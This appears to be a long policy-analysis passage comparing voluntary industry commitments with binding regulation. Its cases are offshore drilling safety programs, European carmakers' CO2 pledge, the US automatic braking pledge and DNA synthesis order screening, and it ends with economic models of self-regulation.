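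BSEE blamed the problem partly on the regulation, which it thought focused on documentation and did too little to make companies manage risk as a whole. The industry had predicted much the same in 2009. A National Academies committee had also warned the agency, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Offshore Safety and Environmental Management Systems*, to judge attitudes and actions more than paperwork. But the industry's alternative was to keep safety programs voluntary, and nearly half of operators had no program under that policy.

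A later report, *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (National Academies, 2023), was more positive and counted the mandate among several strong improvements since the blowout. It also found "little evidence" that companies were working together on safety culture, according to Safety+Health's *More than a decade after Deepwater Horizon, report looks at offshore oil*. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the mandate, because new well-control rules, a dedicated safety agency and better-targeted inspections arrived in the same years. The mandate also covered every operator, which left no comparison group, and disasters on the scale of Macondo are too rare for their absence since 2010 to be strong evidence that the mandate worked.

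### The criticism that industry sets a low bar

The commission thought API's lobbying made it an unreliable source of safety standards. Industry representatives had told it that API's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator," a level that almost every operator could easily reach. Because the Interior Department relied on these standards, their weaknesses passed into federal regulation. For example, there were no meaningful federal rules on testing a well's cement or on the pressure test that shows whether a well is sealed. API replied that the commission had cast doubt on a whole industry because of one accident, and pointed to safety measures the industry had taken since (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*).

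RP 75 only partly fits the description, because 46 percent of operators had not adopted it, so it was hardly a standard that everybody already met. Its weakness was more in what it left out. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal body that investigates industrial accidents, urged API to revise RP 75 to focus on preventing major accidents and to add a program on human factors, according to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*. API published a new edition in December 2019, which it said gave more attention to human performance and to how companies working together should manage shared risks (API, 2019).

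The industry's standard had moved ahead of the regulation based on it. The 2010 rule cited the 2004 edition, so auditors in the fourth round still had to apply that text. In July 2025, BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) included a plan to adopt the 2019 edition. *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (BSEE, 2026), issued the following June, updated 40 other industry standards and added 23, most of them about measuring oil and gas. The agency expected no extra costs "because industry currently uses these standards." RP 75 was not among the safety standards it listed.

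Even if BSEE adopts the newer edition, the requirement may not last. The 2025 agenda also contained a proposal to make future offshore regulations expire after five years unless the Interior Department extends them. In July 2026 the department merged its two offshore bureaus. Democrats and environmentalists objected that the merger undid a reform made after the disaster (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

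## Two carmakers' pledges: carbon dioxide in Europe, automatic braking in the United States

The offshore drilling standard mostly required companies to have procedures, so outsiders found it hard to judge how well a company followed it. Carmakers have twice made promises that were easier to check. In 1998 European manufacturers promised to cut their average new car's carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions to 140 grams per kilometer by 2008. In 2016 twenty manufacturers promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new cars in the United States by September 2022. The European manufacturers missed their target and became subject to a law with fines. In the United States automatic braking became standard, but a carmakers' trade association then sued to block a rule requiring better systems.

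### The European agreement of 1998

Governments set the goal before the carmakers made their pledge. In June 1996 the Council, which represents the EU's member states, decided that the average new car should emit no more than 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer (g/km) by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest, down from 186 g/km in 1995. A gasoline car that emits 120 g/km burns about 5 liters per 100 kilometers.

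The Council wanted the industry to make "the major contribution" through a negotiated agreement. The European Parliament objected and in 1997 called for binding limits, with goals even more ambitious than the Council's. The European Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (1998) reports that on June 29, 1998, the Commission, which proposes EU laws, declared at Parliament's invitation that it would "consider the introduction of binding legislation" if its talks with the carmakers failed. The European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA) delivered its commitment within about a month.

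ACEA promised an average of 140 g/km of CO2 by 2008, a cut of 25 percent from 1995. That would close about 70 percent of the gap between the 1995 average and the Council's goal, and the Commission expected taxes and fuel-economy labels to help close the rest. ACEA made the promise on the assumption that it was a "complete and sufficient substitute for all new regulatory measures" on fuel consumption or CO2.

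ACEA's promise also depended on cleaner fuels being available, foreign competitors making equivalent efforts, and no measure hampering the spread of direct-injection engines. If the commitment hurt employment or competitiveness, the two sides would review it. Japanese and Korean manufacturers later promised to reach 140 g/km by 2009.

ACEA's 11 carmaking members agreed to "make every endeavour" to help reach the collective target, but none had a target of its own. To avoid distorting competition, the agreement also kept individual companies' results out of the Commission's official reports. A company that lagged behind would therefore face no penalty and could expect no official embarrassment, which gave each one some reason to leave the work to the others.

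For 2003, ACEA gave an "estimated target range" of 165 to 170 g/km and added that this was not "a commitment of any sort." The Commission treated it as a checkpoint anyway. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999) stated that the Commission intended to propose a law if ACEA missed the 2008 target or made too little progress toward it, unless the causes lay outside ACEA's control. This was an if-then commitment by the government, and unlike DuPont's it had numbers and dates.

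### Yearly progress and the shortfall

The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community’s integrated approach* (2010) contains the final figures, corrected for a small change in the official test.

| Year | European makers (g/km) | Japanese makers (g/km) | Korean makers (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 169.2 | 179.6 | 184.2 |
| 2001 | 167.0 | 176.6 | 185.5 |
| 2002 | 164.4 | 173.7 | 183.5 |
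| 2003 | 162.5 | 172.0 | 178.7 |
| 2004 | 160.7 | 169.7 | 167.5 |
| 2005 | 160.0 | 166.2 | 166.6 |
| 2006 | 159.7 | 161.4 | 164.3 |
| 2007 | 157.0 | 159.5 | 161.1 |
| 2008 | 152.3 | 153.7 | 151.5 |
| 2009 | 145.1 | 142.6 | 141.8 |

In 2003 the European makers did better than their estimated range, so they passed the one checkpoint that might have brought an early law. ACEA had predicted a slow start and a faster finish, but its average fell by only 2.8 g/km over the next three years. That left almost 20 g/km to cut in the two years after 2006. ACEA finished 2008 at 152.3 g/km, 12.3 g/km above its target. Measured from the 1995 market average, European makers had delivered a little under three quarters of the promised cut. The Japanese and Korean makers missed their 2009 targets by 2.6 and 1.8 g/km.

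The European Commission reported in *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* (2007) that engineers had made cars more efficient, but that the cars had also become much bigger and more powerful. It could find no visible effect from the labels, and the Council had not adopted the Commission's proposal to tie car taxes to CO2. These government failures only partly excuse the carmakers, because ACEA had assumed in 1998 that it could reach 140 g/km without any new tax measures.

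### Regulation 443/2009

In February 2007, before the deadline, the Commission concluded that the voluntary agreement "did not succeed" and that a law was necessary. Its argument depended at least as much on the 120 g/km goal, which governments had by then moved to 2012, as on the 140 g/km that the industry had promised. The carmakers might have faced a law even if they had kept their pledge, because emissions would still have been 20 g/km above the goal.

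The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set an average emissions target of 130 g/km for new cars, to be reached through better vehicle technology. Further measures, such as more use of biofuels, were to cut another 10 g/km. The regulation corrected the agreement's weakest features by giving each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and requiring the Commission to publish every company's result each year. Companies could still form pools to meet their targets jointly.

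Legislators phased the limit in. A manufacturer had to count only 65 percent of its new cars in 2012, 75 percent in 2013 and 80 percent in 2014, which let it leave out its highest-emitting models. From 2015 it had to count them all. Through 2018, a company over its target owed €5 per car for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. In 2015, for example, a maker that sold a million cars and exceeded its target by 4 g/km would have owed €140 million. From 2019 every gram cost €95, so the same excess would have cost €380 million.

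The 2012 requirement was an easy first step. The cleanest 65 percent of cars sold in 2009 already averaged less than 130 g/km, so the industry as a whole met the requirement three years early, although the Commission lacked the data to tell which companies did. The full limit applied five years after the Council's original deadline for the stricter goal of 120 g/km. The regulation also set a much stricter target of 95 g/km for 2020.

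Carbon dioxide emissions from European makers' cars fell faster once a law to limit them was coming, by 2.7 g/km in 2007, 4.7 in 2008 and 7.2 in 2009. The Commission thought companies might have begun preparing for the new limits. But a recession was also pushing buyers toward smaller cars, and several governments were paying people to scrap old ones, so these figures alone don't show how much of the drop was due to the law.

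### What the agreement did to the law

The agreement took the place of legislation for almost nine years, though it may not have delayed a law by that long. Parliament wanted binding limits in 1998, but the member governments had asked for an agreement, and a law needed the approval of both. The carmakers' promise may have displaced only a bill that lacked the governments' support.

The agreement did make the eventual law easier to write. The unit of measurement, grams per kilometer, came from the Council's earlier goal, but the agreement contributed a working system for applying it. The Commission had wanted to check ACEA's progress with data from outside the industry, and in 2000 the EU set up a scheme to monitor the emissions of new cars. The preamble to the 2009 regulation describes the law as building on this "well-established process." Legislators also followed the voluntary commitments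 when deciding which cars and which kinds of improvement counted toward the limit.

The yearly figures provided evidence for regulation. They showed that better technology could cut emissions substantially, and the Commission pointed out that car prices had risen more slowly than inflation over the same period. This made it hard for the industry to argue that cuts were impossible or ruinous, or that it would make enough of them without regulation.

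### The American braking pledge of 2016

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect an imminent crash, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver does not react in time. In September 2015 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body backed by insurers, challenged carmakers to make it standard. Ten companies agreed that month, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. DOT and IIHS Announce Historic Commitment from 10 Automakers* (2015). IEEE Spectrum's *10 Automakers Promise Automatic Emergency Braking in All Their U.S. Cars* reported that some safety advocates still wanted a compulsory rule.

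By March 2016 the number had grown to 20 companies with more than 99 percent of the US market. According to NHTSA's *U.S. DOT and IIHS announce historic commitment of 20 automakers* (2016), the companies would fit automatic brakes on virtually all cars and light trucks weighing up to 8,500 pounds by September 1, 2022, and on trucks of up to 10,000 pounds by September 1, 2025. NHTSA estimated that this would make the technology standard three years sooner than a formal rule could. IIHS forecast that the head start would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries.

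Carmakers could keep the pledge mainly by fitting proven equipment to more of their models. It called for a level of performance that existing crash data had shown to be useful. NHTSA described better capabilities as "just beginning to emerge," and the pledge left pedestrian detection to further research.

In their first update, NHTSA and IIHS announced that only four of the 20 companies had made automatic braking standard on more than half of their 2017 models. In November 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, described it as "standard on almost all light-duty vehicles" and credited it with preventing "countless crashes."

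That praise does not measure the pledge's effect, and the figure of 28,000 crashes was a forecast made on the day of the announcement. Even a precise count of the crashes these brakes prevent would not be enough, because carmakers were already selling the technology and would have kept adding it to more cars without the pledge. A researcher would also need to know how quickly they would have done so.

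The claim about speed is also hard to test. A rule that took three years longer than the pledge would have applied from about 2025, but the actual rule does not apply until 2029 at the earliest, so the pledge beat the rule by more than NHTSA predicted. However, regulators had less reason to hurry once nearly every company had promised to fit the brakes, and the rule they eventually wrote is far more demanding than the pledge. The comparison therefore does not show how long a modest rule would have taken in 2016.

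### The 2024 rule

In November 2021, ten months before the companies' main deadline, Congress passed an infrastructure law that directed the Department of Transportation to require automatic braking on all new passenger vehicles and to set minimum performance standards. This wrote the companies' promise into law and let NHTSA set standards that went beyond it, which the agency did in May 2024.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a revised version issued that November, sets out the requirements. In track tests at up to 62 miles per hour, a car must stop without touching the vehicle ahead. It must also avoid hitting a pedestrian dummy. Outside the test track, the system must work at up to 90 miles per hour for vehicles and about 45 for pedestrians. Two more tests check that cars don't brake for no reason. According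 to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a note by three lawyers (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. Most manufacturers had until September 1, 2029, to comply.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, whose members include General Motors, Toyota and Volkswagen, asked NHTSA to reconsider. It objected mainly to the ban on any contact, and wanted the agency to allow contact at up to 6 miles per hour. Because results vary from run to run, it also wanted a car to pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven. It pointed out that none of the vehicles in NHTSA's 2020 research had met all the requirements. In the 2023 research, one vehicle avoided contact at every speed and in every scenario, but not on every run of the hardest test.

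The Alliance also argued that the cars tested in 2023 could not support the rule, because their makers had designed them only to meet the 2016 commitment. If so, at least some designs had aimed no higher than the pledge. But this could equally support NHTSA's case, since the cars had nearly met a much higher standard than the one their engineers were aiming for. Given five years to work toward the higher standard, the engineers might well meet it.

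NHTSA made roughly that reply. It noted that the successful car cost less than the market average, and that the law lets the agency require technology that manufacturers have not yet fully developed. It also cited rapid improvement in IIHS tests, where the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car in every run at about 43 miles per hour rose from 10 percent in the 2023 model year to 56 percent in 2024. NHTSA's argument resembles Learned Hand's reasoning about tugboat radios, in which one operator's practice counted against all the others. The evidence was thinner here, because 43 miles per hour is well short of 62 and the best car had not passed every run. NHTSA rejected the main requests but clarified some details, such as the warning signals.

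### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

The Alliance sued on January 17, 2025, three days before President Trump returned to office. Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025) quoted its argument that the requirements were "practically impossible with available technology." Its complaints were mostly about performance, but it asked for the repeal of the whole rule. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) praised automatic braking as "game-changing" and credited carmakers with developing it. The director of safety advocacy at Consumer Reports, the product-testing organization that had helped monitor the pledge, called the suit "profoundly disappointing" in the organization's *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency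 braking rule*.

In February 2025 the new administration told the court that the department was reviewing the rule, and the judges put the case on hold before reaching the merits. It was still on hold in April 2026, when Harris and colleagues described manufacturers as in limbo. A win for the carmakers would have settled little, because the 2021 law would still require the department to set some minimum standard.

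On November 24, 2026, the agency proposed to give most manufacturers until September 1, 2031, and small ones until 2032. The 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts the proposal after public comment, although NHTSA's headline, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the extension sound final. The speed and no-contact requirements also remain for now, but NHTSA asked for comments on whether they are practicable.

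Morrison justified the delay by saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected." Early tests had shown that 2025 models still struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in poor light. These results support the carmakers' view that the 2029 deadline was tight, but they are not conclusive. No 2025 model had to meet the standard, and companies had less reason to invest in meeting it once the government announced that it was reconsidering. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes its statement that the decision was "particularly confounding" because the same department was speeding approval of self-driving cars, which depend on automatic braking.

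### A missed target and a kept promise

Government moved first in both cases, but in different ways. The Commission's negotiations were backed by a demand for binding limits, and it announced in advance what would happen if the carmakers failed. NHTSA asked carmakers to act voluntarily, arguing that this would be faster than regulation.

The European carmakers promised to meet a carbon dioxide target, and official statistics showed every year how far they were from it. When they fell short, supporters of a law could cite the industry's own target as a minimum that it had failed to reach. The American pledge was mainly to install automatic braking. Once nearly every car had it, the remaining argument was about how well it should work. The companies had promised little about that, so they could oppose the rule without breaking their pledge.

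Whether carmakers kept a pledge does not fully explain whether a law followed. Congress legislated on braking before the pledge's deadline. The two laws also differed in how strict they were at first. The EU's first step required, on average, no more than the industry had already achieved by 2009, while NHTSA set a standard that no car it tested had met on every run. The American carmakers might have fought a rule that strict whatever they had promised in 2016, and might have accepted one that required only the brakes they were already fitting.

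## DNA synthesis companies and the screening of orders

The leading makers of synthetic DNA voluntarily check their customers and orders for danger, and they have asked legislators to make their competitors do the same. American carmakers, by contrast, sued to block a rule on brakes they were already fitting. In early December 2026, 17 years after the DNA companies agreed on a common procedure, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom still had no law requiring these checks.

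### What the companies sell and what they check

A customer sends a DNA synthesis company a sequence of the four chemical letters of DNA, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Researchers use such orders to develop vaccines and drugs and to study how genes work. Many companies also make RNA, and the term "nucleic acids" covers both. Other companies sell benchtop synthesizers, which customers use to make DNA in their own laboratories.

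Some orders could be dangerous because synthetic DNA can be used to make a virus. In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without using any live virus. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), one of them said the work was meant as a warning about terrorism. In 2018, a Canadian team used synthetic DNA to make horsepox, a relative of smallpox. Buying DNA is only one step toward making a working pathogen, and experts disagree about how much skill the other steps require.

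Companies compare each order with databases of genes from dangerous pathogens and genes for toxins, and an expert examines any match. They also check that the buyer is who they claim to be and, for worrying sequences, has a legitimate use for the material.

### The 2009 protocol

Companies began screening before any government asked them to. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the American firm Blue Heron Biotech agreed to test software that compared orders with the genomes of tightly controlled pathogens. In 2004, Congress made unauthorized synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime carrying at least 25 years in prison, but it defined the virus so broadly that the ban arguably covered the vaccine strain. DNA companies worried that filling an ordinary order could make them party to a felony.

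In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian*, using an invented company name, bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium to prevent misuse, lobby for well-drafted regulation, and avoid another law like the one from 2004. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

In 2009 gene synthesis companies proposed two new procedures for screening orders. A group of German firms drafted a code under which human experts reviewed suspicious orders. GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, proposed an automatic check against a preselected list, which would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected that many firms already had better screening, and the two companies dropped the idea within months. In November they and three other companies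 founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), with a protocol very similar to the stricter, more expensive German code.

Under the IGSC protocol, members screen every order. When screening flags an order, an expert decides whether to accept it, refuse it or investigate the customer further. Members independently verify anyone who orders a regulated pathogen's DNA and ask what it is for. They keep screening records for eight years.

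### Government guidance in 2010 and 2023

In December 2006, a federal advisory board recommended making common screening standards compulsory and restricting purchases made with federal research money to companies that met them. The officials who took up its report in 2007 preferred voluntary guidance, which they could update more easily than a law as the science changed and which required no new regulatory system.

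The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published draft guidance eight days after the IGSC announced its protocol, and the final version in October 2010. Both sides had been working on the problem for years, so the order of those dates means little. The IGSC found the draft largely consistent with its protocol, but some in the industry complained that the guidance set a lower standard than companies had already accepted. The guidance mostly described what leading firms already did and did not require other firms to do the same.

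Government and industry then borrowed from each other. The IGSC's 2017 protocol, written partly to help members follow the HHS guidance, reserved DNA from regulated pathogens for "bona fide" laboratories and companies. HHS adopted the term in its 2023 guidance, which was also much broader than the 2010 version. It covered RNA, shorter sequences, and harmful genes from organisms that no law controls, and it made recommendations to buyers, resellers and makers of benchtop synthesizers. The IGSC revised its protocol again in 2024 to match, though both the guidance and the protocol remained voluntary.

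### Federal research money as leverage

The government first tried to make screening compulsory through research funding. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research center, had found that most companies followed the guidance. It suggested that requiring screening as a condition of federal grants would give companies a strong incentive to comply, because grantees bought so much of the DNA. President Biden ordered such a condition in October 2023, and the White House issued the details in 2024. From April 26, 2025, researchers with federal life-science funding were to buy only from suppliers that declared they screened orders. Nobody would check those declarations at first. Biden had told two agencies to develop standards and stress tests, but neither had finished when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

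On May 5, 2025, nine days after the condition's start date, Trump signed his own order. It gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework so that the rules would be easier to enforce, and 180 days to plan how to extend screening beyond federally funded research. They missed both deadlines. Epstein and colleagues report that some researchers were no longer sure whether even the 2023 guidance applied. The order was meant to strengthen screening, but it had left the country without a working requirement for 18 months.

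The replacement came on November 5, 2026. It is considerably tougher, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organization. Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers, which must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also run mock attacks on suppliers' screening. Benchtop machines may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorized. Violators can lose their funding at once and be barred from federal money for up to five years. Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years, as IGSC members have promised to do since 2009, but the government testing goes beyond anything in the companies' protocol.

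The policy takes full effect in October 2027, if NIST can do the work in time. 王 (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that the money would arrive. A later president can also rewrite the policy, as Trump did with Biden's.

### Where binding law stands

The new US policy covers only buyers with federal funding. An estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens receives no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Pathogen and export rules make companies liable for supplying certain sequences to unauthorized customers, whether or not those customers are federally funded. Screening helps companies avoid such sales, but no statute requires it.

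Two bills in Congress would make screening mandatory for DNA synthesis companies. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in January by the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would direct the Commerce Department to require all suppliers to screen orders and customers. Companies could be fined up to $750,000, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* records that a House bill followed on August 31 and went to committee. Neither bill had passed by mid-November, when NTI was hoping for a combined bill in the next Congress.

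The House has passed a milder bill, sent to the Senate in July 2026, that would give NIST $5 million a year to develop screening standards, according to BillTrack50. The standards would be voluntary, and the House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* promotes the bill as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation."

California has gone a little further than Congress. A 2022 law requires the California State University system to adopt purchasing guidance that favors suppliers with safeguards, and to consider using the IGSC's criteria. A broader bill in Maryland would have fined uncertified suppliers, but it failed in 2021 after the state's technology council argued that the federal government should handle the issue.

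The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require every company selling synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders and verify customers. National authorities would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5 percent of a company's annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expected the EU to adopt the act in 2027. The United Kingdom's detailed screening guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary.

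### How much of the market screens

Only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). This figure counts small and large suppliers equally and misses companies that screen without saying so. Mehta and Hopkins found that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened while smaller ones were inconsistent, so the share of orders screened is probably much higher than one in ten. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026).

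A US law could reach far beyond American companies. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of worldwide purchases. Foreign suppliers would have to screen orders to keep those customers, so the law might affect about half of all orders.

Companies that screen orders may still miss dangerous ones. In a 2024 test, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped DNA from which a skilled person could have reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. Zakaria and colleagues describe the buyer as a fictitious organization with no laboratory. The IGSC maintained that its members had screened correctly and called the study misleading, saying the suppliers knew that the orders were connected to well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. IGSC membership made little difference in the test, as 12 of the 13 members and 24 of the 25 other companies shipped the material.

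### Why the norm stayed voluntary

Cost kept some suppliers from adopting the norm. Experts who investigate suspicious orders are expensive, and as the price of DNA has fallen, screening has become a larger share of the cost of each order. A supplier that skips screening can charge less and deliver faster. The preamble to the new US policy acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with such suppliers.

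This also helps explain why big companies such as Twist and Ginkgo have endorsed bills to require screening. Like DuPont after the aerosol ban, they want their competitors to carry the same burden. The rules may even give them an advantage, since large firms can absorb the cost of compliance more easily, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules could entrench them. But industry support should make a law easier to pass, so the long delay needs other explanations.

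One reason regulators have been slower to require DNA screening is that no known attack has used mail-order DNA. Offshore drilling regulators made their industry's standard compulsory within six months of a fatal blowout. DNA screening has had no such disaster, only demonstrations and a newspaper stunt, which tended to lead to reports and reviews. For example, the White House began reconsidering the 2010 guidance in 2018, but the effort lapsed until 2020.

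Legislators also lacked a good definition of a dangerous sequence. The advisory board warned in 2006 that scientists did not agree on one, and a National Academies study found in 2010 that nobody could reliably predict from a sequence alone whether it would cause disease. Companies can leave doubtful cases to their experts, but legislators have to specify what a law with penalties covers, and the smallpox statute had already failed to do this clearly.

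Some experts did not want a law. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity scholar at Johns Hopkins University, praised the 2010 guidance as cheap and adaptable and argued against stricter oversight, but by 2021 she was testifying for a Maryland bill to make screening compulsory. Others still regard screening requirements as largely symbolic, because universities and funders already supervise the laboratories that buy most of the DNA.

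Responsibility was also split among several agencies. HHS wrote the guidance and shares control of dangerous pathogens with the Agriculture Department. The Commerce Department controls exports, the FBI takes reports of suspicious orders, and Biden's order gave further tasks to NIST and the Department of Homeland Security. None of them was responsible for regulating DNA companies specifically. In Congress, the two bills to make screening compulsory went to different committees. Mehta and Hopkins say the obstacles include conflicts over jurisdiction and the fact that Congress passes very few laws.

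The companies' good behavior may have reduced the pressure for a law. Officials chose voluntary guidance in 2007, and widespread compliance gave them little reason to reconsider. There is little sign that the leading firms intended to forestall a law. Their first consortium wanted a sound regulatory structure in place before anything bad happened.

### What AI added

Concern about AI put screening on the White House agenda. Biden's 2023 AI order was the first to make screening a condition of federal funding, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also listed screening as a priority. Because the screening requirement was part of Biden's AI order, Trump put the screening framework in doubt when he revoked that order.

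Advocates cite AI for two reasons. The first is that it gives more people the knowledge to misuse DNA. Wormuth, the president of NTI, wrote in June 2026 that AI now outperforms many virologists with doctorates on questions about technical laboratory skills. If expertise is less of a barrier, controlling who can get the physical material matters more.

The second argument is that AI can design harmful proteins that do not closely resemble anything on a list. In October 2025 a team including scientists from Microsoft and two DNA companies showed that some screening tools missed such designs. After the team patched the software, it caught all but 3 percent. This result is a reason to keep improving screening and an argument against a law that fixes a list of sequences for years. It also supports the Senate bill's audits and NIST's testing, since a supplier's promise to screen is little evidence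 of what its software can detect.

In June 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed an open letter asking legislators to make screening compulsory, as Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported. The letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, describes its signers as having "a wide range of views" on AI policy. They may have agreed more easily because the duties would fall on DNA suppliers rather than on AI developers.

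AI is probably not the only reason for the recent activity. Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three from 2006 to 2018, and they cite the coronavirus pandemic and intelligence reports of foreign bioweapons programs as other causes. Many of the 18 were letters, reports or bills that did not become law.

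## Whether voluntary action hastens or forestalls regulation: models and experiments

The DNA companies' voluntary screening may have reduced the pressure for a law, but it also showed that a law would be practical. Economists have modeled both effects. In one model, firms restrain themselves just enough that nobody finds it worthwhile to campaign for regulation. In another, a firm does more than the law requires so that the government will demand the same of its competitors. Experiments on how voluntary programs change people's support for regulation have also produced mixed results.

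### Doing just enough to forestall a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) bases its model of how companies forestall regulation on the high cost of political campaigns. People who want less pollution have to learn how it affects them and which policies would help, and then agree on a strategy. Firms are few and know their own costs, so they can organize much more cheaply, and the model sets their organizing cost at zero.

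Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens see the result and decide whether to pay to organize. If they do, both sides lobby, and their spending determines the legal standard. The firms then produce and sell their goods under whatever standard applies.

Suppose each unit of pollution cut is worth 10 to citizens, a campaign would win a law requiring a cut of 10 units, and organizing the campaign costs citizens 30. A campaign would leave citizens with 100 − 30 = 70. If firms voluntarily cut 7 units, citizens already have 70 and gain nothing by organizing. The firms avoid cutting the other 3 units and save their lobbying expenses.

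Firms need to offer less when it is harder for citizens to organize. If organizing costs 60, offering 4 units is enough to prevent it. If it costs 100, citizens will not organize even when firms do nothing, so firms do nothing.

This arithmetic assumes that a campaign would end at 10 units whatever the firms had already done. In the full model, firms cannot undo their voluntary cuts, and a campaign adds to them. Suppose each voluntary unit raises the eventual total by 0.2. If V is the voluntary cut, citizens choose not to organize only when 10V is at least 10(10 + 0.2V) − 30, so firms must cut 8.75 units instead of 7. If organizing cost only 10, firms would have to cut 11.25 units, more than the law would have required if they had done nothing. Unless lobbying is very expensive, they would do better to make no voluntary cuts and fight the law. As the threat of regulation grows, voluntary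 action can therefore increase up to a point and then stop.

Each firm would also like the others to make the cuts, because it benefits from the weaker law their efforts bring about even if it does nothing. Firms acting separately can forestall a law only when the necessary cuts are small enough that each firm finds it worthwhile to do its part, knowing that the effort would otherwise fail. An industry agreement lets them forestall laws in more cases.

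### Who gains from forestalling

Maxwell and colleagues concluded that, under certain conditions, citizens and firms both gain when voluntary cuts persuade citizens not to fight for a law. In the example with 8.75 voluntary units, citizens receive 87.5 and pay for no campaign. They would have ended up with 70 if the firms had done nothing and they had fought for the law. The voluntary cuts would leave citizens with more even if they fought, so if they still choose not to fight, they must be better off. The firms gain too, or they would not have made the cuts.

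The economists concluded that antitrust authorities should let companies agree on pollution limits, since coordination makes beneficial self-regulation more likely. They also urged governments to be careful about funding consumer advocates, because if organizing becomes too easy, firms may abandon voluntary pollution cuts and leave everyone with a more expensive political fight.

Both conclusions depend on the model's assumptions, including that lobbying by either side has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. The model also assumes that the voluntary cuts are irreversible, as when a company builds a cleaner process into its factory or sells a conservation group the right to decide how it logs a forest. If a company could reverse its cuts after the campaign had dissolved, citizens would have no reason to settle for them.

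The comparison is also with an imperfect political process, not the best possible policy. Citizens far outnumber firms, so each citizen is more tempted to leave the lobbying to others, and campaigns win weaker standards than would be best for society. Self-regulation can leave the standard even further from the ideal. The calculation counts only the firms and their customers, so a bargain that suits both groups could leave other people worse off if the product endangers them.

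### The evidence from toxic chemicals

A 1986 US law made factories report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals, and the government first published the figures in 1989. Maxwell and colleagues looked at 17 of these chemicals whose release was not then regulated. Their total emissions fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. The model predicts a fall, because disclosure had made it easier for citizens to find out who was polluting. But no figures existed from before 1987, so the economists could not tell how much of the fall disclosure had caused.

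They instead compared states. They measured how easily citizens could organize by membership in two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, which averaged 2.2 people per thousand residents. One additional member per thousand was associated with a drop in emissions per dollar of industrial output equal to about 5 percent of the average rate. Because pollution itself might affect membership, the economists used the membership predicted from a state's education, voting and other characteristics.

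The states' emissions rates also converged, except for Montana's. The economists suggested that Montana's citizens still found it too hard to gain political influence in a state that a copper company had dominated for decades.

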